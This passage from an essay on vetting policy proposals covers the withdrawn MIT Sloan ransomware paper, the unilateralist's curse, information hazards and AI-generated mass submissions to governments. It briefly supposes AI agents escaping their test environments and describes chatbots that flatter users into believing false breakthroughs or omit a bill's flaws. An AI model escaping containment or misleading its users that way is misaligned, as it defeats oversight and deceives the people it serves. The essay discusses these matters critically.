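In late October Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" on the social network Mastodon. He pointed out that its sources didn't support it, and that it described malware that had disappeared years earlier as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, wrote that he had burst out laughing at the title. Hutchins had become well known in 2017 for stopping the WannaCry outbreak, which the paper gave as an example of an AI-powered attack.

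MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and said it was updating it. Siegel said the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). Few experts would have objected to a paper that claimed only that. MIT Sloan also removed the paper from its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which now carries an editor's note above the text.

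Siegel and his colleagues wrote for executives, but there is no public record of a company that changed its spending because of what they wrote. The risk was that some companies would buy protection against the wrong thing. Beaumont said most real attacks begin with stolen passwords and accounts that lack a second login check, and a company can fix much of that without buying any AI.

### Endorsement instead of checking

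People who passed these claims on mostly relied on the reputation of a person or institution. Carlson relied on Stanford's reputation, journalists relied on Acemoglu's and MIT's, and none of them seems to have asked what those reputations guaranteed. The endorsers could not check the claims either. Acemoglu had read the preprint but could not see where its data came from, and Musk had no way to judge a drug.

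Rigano's link to Stanford was false, and one phone call would have exposed it. The MIT affiliations were real but did not prevent either mistake, because a university doesn't verify everything its students and staff post online. Affiliations helped the papers spread. If Dana had posted the same ransomware figure without one, trade journalists would probably have ignored it, or at least asked how she got it.

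Qualifications also disappeared as the claims spread. Musk wrote only that chloroquine was "maybe worth considering", and two days later Rigano announced a cure on national television. The body of the ransomware paper at least attributed attacks to groups that used AI, but the headlines omitted that wording.

Anybody could easily have exposed the ransomware paper by searching the advisories for "AI", yet it was public for more than six months before its critics forced MIT Sloan to withdraw it. Beaumont had no authority over the business school, and his criticism is one of the clearer examples of an outsider changing what an institution does. Other experts were also objecting, though, and one of them would probably have succeeded before long. Dana could also do this work, since it takes patience and knowledge of the subject more than access.

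Beaumont could correct the paper because it was public and listed its sources. An error in a private memo is harder to catch. If Dana sends a congressional aide a wrong figure and the aide puts it straight into a briefing, people who could spot the mistake may never see where the figure came from. We know about these three cases because somebody found the mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how often mistakes go unnoticed or how long most of them last.

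### Three kinds of cost

The hydroxychloroquine document contributed to a bad decision that harmed people who needed the drug and people who took it unnecessarily. The MIT preprint and the ransomware paper have no known link to any particular decision, so the known harm from them is mainly to reputation and trust.

Damage to reputations doesn't always fall on the people responsible. The FDA was harshly criticised for putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). Bright, who had objected, lost his post. Todaro did well for a time. In late July 2020, six weeks after the FDA withdrew its authorisation, he and other doctors who promoted the drug met Vice President Mike Pence. A campaigner who saw only that meeting might conclude that exaggeration works. Acemoglu and Autor limited the damage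 to their own reputations by reporting their doubts and then publicly correcting the record. Most of the people who had spread the findings did less.

A false alarm can also make officials less willing to believe the next person with a sound warning. This harm is the hardest to measure, because officials who ignore a warning rarely explain that an earlier one made them doubtful. But the ransomware paper shows how it could happen. The critics were right about 2023 and 2024, but criminals then did begin to use AI more. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) reports that hacking groups were actively using it by April 2026. That same month Megan Stifel, the head of the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from government and industry, told Congress that the threat from ransomware had decreased over five years, but warned that AI-enabled tools could undo many of the recent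 gains in cybersecurity (*Testimony of Megan Stifel*, 2026). There is no sign that lawmakers disbelieved her, but anyone who remembered the 80% figure and its withdrawal had a reason to be suspicious of such warnings.

This third harm falls mostly on others, so people who make false claims have too little reason to avoid it. Suppose Dana counts every security incident at OpenAI as an escape because its agents escaped once, which is roughly how the ransomware paper counted attacks. A trade association could find the mistake in an afternoon and use it for years against other researchers, including those who had counted correctly.

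## When should a proposal be held back, and how can it be checked first?

Suppose five researchers separately think of a rule requiring AI companies to publish every near miss within 24 hours. The rule would do more harm than good, because companies would stop recording near misses. Four of the researchers see this and drop the idea. The fifth doesn't, and emails the proposal to a committee chair.

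When any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits of acting tends to decide what happens, even if all of them want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

### How the curse works

Suppose the rule's true value is −1, where a negative number means more harm than good. Each researcher estimates that value with a random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A researcher wrongly judges the rule to be good if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 58%. With ten researchers, it is 82%.

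These figures assume that each person acts whenever their own estimate is above zero, that the result is the same whoever acts, and that the errors are independent and unbiased. Real errors often aren't independent. If all ten researchers relied on the same blog post, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one misjudges the rule would be closer to 16% than to 82%.

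Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, as one historical example. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The simplest remedy is for the people involved to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if they can't identify one another or still disagree afterwards.

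Someone who can't consult the others can require a higher estimate of a proposal's value before acting. If Dana is the only person who thinks a rule is good, that is a reason to doubt it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the estimate should be when proposals are as likely to be bad as good. If only one person can act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, the threshold rises to 1.

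People can also let the group decide while keeping their own opinion, by following existing laws and customs, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed after a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, settled on safety guidelines.

### The case against waiting for consent

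A group can also lose good proposals if any one member can block them, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The table below applies the same assumptions to five people judging a harmful proposal worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

| Who has to agree | Harmful proposal goes ahead | Good proposal goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 99.99% |
| At least three | 3% | 97% |
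| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring everyone's consent stops almost all harmful proposals, but also most good ones. In AI governance, some of those who refuse may profit from the current rules. AI companies can keep training models while everyone else negotiates, so a failure to agree usually suits them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people already have plenty of reasons not to act alone, including loyalty to friends and fear of punishment. It names Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among the people who did good by defying those around them. But a list of famous successes is subject to survivorship bias.

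Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, since the public also had an interest in the war. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and a vote among departing employees might well have gone against him too, because most of them had signed.

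A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a majority's view can also come from one person, so Dana would learn little from consulting ten people who all defer to the same researcher.

How much the curse matters depends on what happens after somebody acts. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considered future AI to be all three.

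Most proposals for a law, like the chemist's drug, are checked by others before they take effect. Dana's definition of a near miss would have to get past congressional staff, company lobbyists, a committee, two chambers and a president, so she doesn't need anyone's permission to suggest it. She should be more careful with an emergency measure, such as the authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, or a change that one executive can make overnight. The case for holding a proposal back is strongest when its effects would be hard to undo, nobody would check it later, and several well-informed people have independently concluded that it would do harm.

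### Wasil's consultation

Before Akash Wasil went to Washington in 2023, he consulted ten to twenty people who worked on AI governance. Most thought talking to Congress was important but weren't sure he should do it. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go. His employer approved the trip, and he started with a few meetings to see how they went before arranging dozens more.

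In his dialogue with hath, Akash Wasil recalls that rumours still spread that he had acted unilaterally. He disputes this, but wishes he had circulated a document explaining his reasoning, listing the people he had consulted and setting out the risks. Thomas Larsen did so when he started the Center for AI Policy. Wasil also thinks demanding consensus can mean nothing gets done, which he says favours the leading AI companies.

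Wasil was right not to treat one objection among ten to twenty opinions as a veto. The objector's reason would matter more than how many people objected, but Wasil doesn't give the reason. If the objector knew, for example, that a newcomer had recently offended an important committee, that objection might have outweighed ten vague expressions of support.

### Proposals that reveal how to do harm

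An information hazard is true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff thought secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy, and that exposing this was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

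Dana could face a smaller version of this choice. If she discovers exactly how an agent got out of its test environment, a full description might persuade a legislator, but it could also help someone repeat the escape at a company that hasn't fixed the flaw. She can send the technical details to the affected companies and tell the legislator only what type of failure it was and how often it has happened.

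It is safer to check a potentially dangerous proposal with one person whose job includes handling such material than to consult widely, because everyone consulted learns the secret. Scientific journals set up a system for such checks in the early 2000s, after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and to seek outside advice, according to Bostrom and colleagues.

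But a company could call an embarrassing incident an information hazard to avoid reporting it. *The Progressive*'s complaint about secrecy was reasonable even if publishing the mechanism was a mistake. A reporting law can deal with this by requiring companies to report the details to a regulator in confidence, with only the totals made public.

### Machine-written letters

An outsider can also do harm by sending too much. A letter to a politician used to show that somebody cared enough to write it, but language models have made that effort almost unnecessary.

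Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. They had students write letters on six subjects, including gun control and taxes, and used GPT-3 to produce similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. One legislator became suspicious of an email from a "single father" named Rebecca. But in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they report that reply rates for the two kinds of letter differed by only 2% overall, with no real difference on three subjects.

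A reply shows that an office thought an email worth answering, but not that the email changed a vote. GPT-3 is also old by now, and legislators in 2020 had little reason to expect machine-written mail. Their offices now expect it. A caseworker for a British MP said that half of the emails her office receives are "some form of AI", according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’*. Another MP's office has stopped answering click-to-send campaigns to concentrate on individual letters (UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*).

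*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 surges in submissions to governments, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI. They include surges in responses to public consultations on local plans in Britain and on energy policy in Japan. Government officials made the link in 58 cases. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method can't show that AI caused the surges or how large its effect was.

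AI-written comments haven't flooded every agency. The Technology Policy Institute ran the comments in two US Federal Communications Commission proceedings through an AI detector and found very few written by AI. This is a small test, since one proceeding had only 61 comments. The institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote it.

Sending a large number of comments may sometimes work. In June 2025, Southern California's air regulator voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them (Takemura 2026, *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, Canary Media). Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten. The comments came through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments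 Swayed California Air Decision*. The Los Angeles Times concluded that they "almost certainly" influenced the board (cited in Takemura 2026). Environmental groups have since asked officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

A similar attempt in Britain failed. In 2023, automated programs sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a government consultation on smoking and vaping. Nearly all of the automated responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Officials excluded them after noticing that they came from a few internet addresses and repeated the same wording. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. The repetition suggests fairly crude software. A language model could have worded each response differently, which would have removed one of the two clues.

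Officials can't solve the problem by ignoring everything that sounds machine-written. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of biomedical papers at the end of 2025 were written with LLM help, and many of them must be sound. Legislators use LLMs too. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a fast-growing share of machine-written text in parliamentary motions, none of it disclosed.

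Governments are therefore changing how they read submissions. A British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). If Dana sent 500 versions of her memo, such a system would probably group them into one theme. Governments could also charge fees or limit submissions, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that these measures often make public services less accessible. People without money or connections would lose most, so an outsider who floods an office with submissions makes it harder for the next outsider to be heard.

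### Breakthroughs that only a chatbot has checked

A chatbot can also mislead its user. Eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) warned that a growing number of people wrongly believed they had made a major discovery with a chatbot's help. Some of their theories added quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and a number of seconds.

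Nobody has counted these people, and eggsyntax accepts that some of the discoveries could be real. This has probably become more likely as models have improved, but an expert who receives dozens of such theories can't check them all. One reader of the post described working on a project much like those it warned about and writing to experts, who never replied. The reader guessed that they were "swamped by loads of nonsense that looks like mine", and eventually decided to prepare the work for peer review because reviewers would have to read it.

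The same thing could happen with policy. Dana can use a chatbot to draft a professional-looking bill within minutes, and the chatbot's answer can include a claim that the bill closes an important gap in the law. The answer may omit that a committee rejected the same clause last year, or that a company could comply by renaming its tests. The aide who opens the bill then has to find the problems that Dana should have found.

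### A sequence of checks

Nobody has tested the following sequence of steps as a whole. Research supports some of the steps, and others are based on advice from people who have done this work. Such advice can be wrong, as ControlAI found when it ignored warnings against using the word "extinction".

1. State the claim so that it can fail. "Companies hide their near misses" is too vague to disprove. "Nine of these 40 incidents fall outside the present reporting rules" could turn out to be wrong, and a critic would know where to look. This is practitioners' advice. eggsyntax recommends a specific prediction, and a test designed to refute it. A reader objected that good science often begins with observation instead, as the discussion of eggsyntax's post shows. The objection is fair, and no test can settle whether companies *ought* to report near misses, but Dana can still make her factual claims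 precise.

2. Ask a hostile expert to review it. Friends tend to share the author's mistakes. Dana could ask an engineer who dislikes regulation to find the worst error in her list, and whether the rule would do harm even if the list is right. If most of several independent reviewers think it would, she should hold it back. The evidence comes from cases such as the ransomware paper, whose errors hostile experts exposed. For a cheap first pass, eggsyntax suggests giving the work to a leading AI model that had no part in it, and deciding beforehand how to respond to a bad verdict.

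3. Test it with one low-stakes reader. An expert can follow a memo that would baffle an aide. Wasil practised in less important meetings and rehearsed with people he knew, asking them for blunt criticism. He warns that congressional staff are too polite to say that a visitor wasted their time. Dana could ask a friend outside the field to read the memo once and explain it back to her. This too is advice, but it costs an afternoon.

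4. Address the person with power over that decision. A sympathetic legislator on the wrong committee can do little with a reporting clause. The advice to look for the right committee comes from people who have worked in Washington, and the New Mexico experiment gives some support for fitting evidence to its reader. One well-aimed memo also adds less to the flood than 500 copies.

5. Give one page and draft wording. An aide can read a page between meetings and can edit a clause more quickly than write one. This is mainly Wasil's advice, though it fits officials' complaints about unclear research. No experiment described here compared a one-page memo with a longer one, or a memo that included a draft clause with one that didn't.

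6. State the uncertainty. An official who knows that a figure is rough can avoid building a strict rule on it. This step has the best experimental evidence, at least on presentation, since Vivalt and Coville's participants took in sample sizes better than margins of error. Beside her "nine of 40", Dana should say that she found the 40 in public reports, which probably miss many incidents.

7. Correct errors publicly. A wrong figure can stay in a briefing long after its author has noticed the mistake, and people will go on citing it, as they did the MIT preprint, until somebody tells them. Dana should post the correction where she posted the claim and also send it to everyone who received the memo, which means keeping a list. The reason is strong, but there is little evidence on whether officials trust people more after a correction. Some may trust them less.

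The first three steps could take Dana several weeks, and an aide with a deadline may give her only a day, so she should finish them before anyone asks. If the aide calls early, she can send only the incidents that somebody else has checked. For example, if the engineer has checked 25 of the 40 entries and found that two describe the same escape, Dana can send 24 incidents, explain why there aren't more, and hold the other 15 entries until he has finished.
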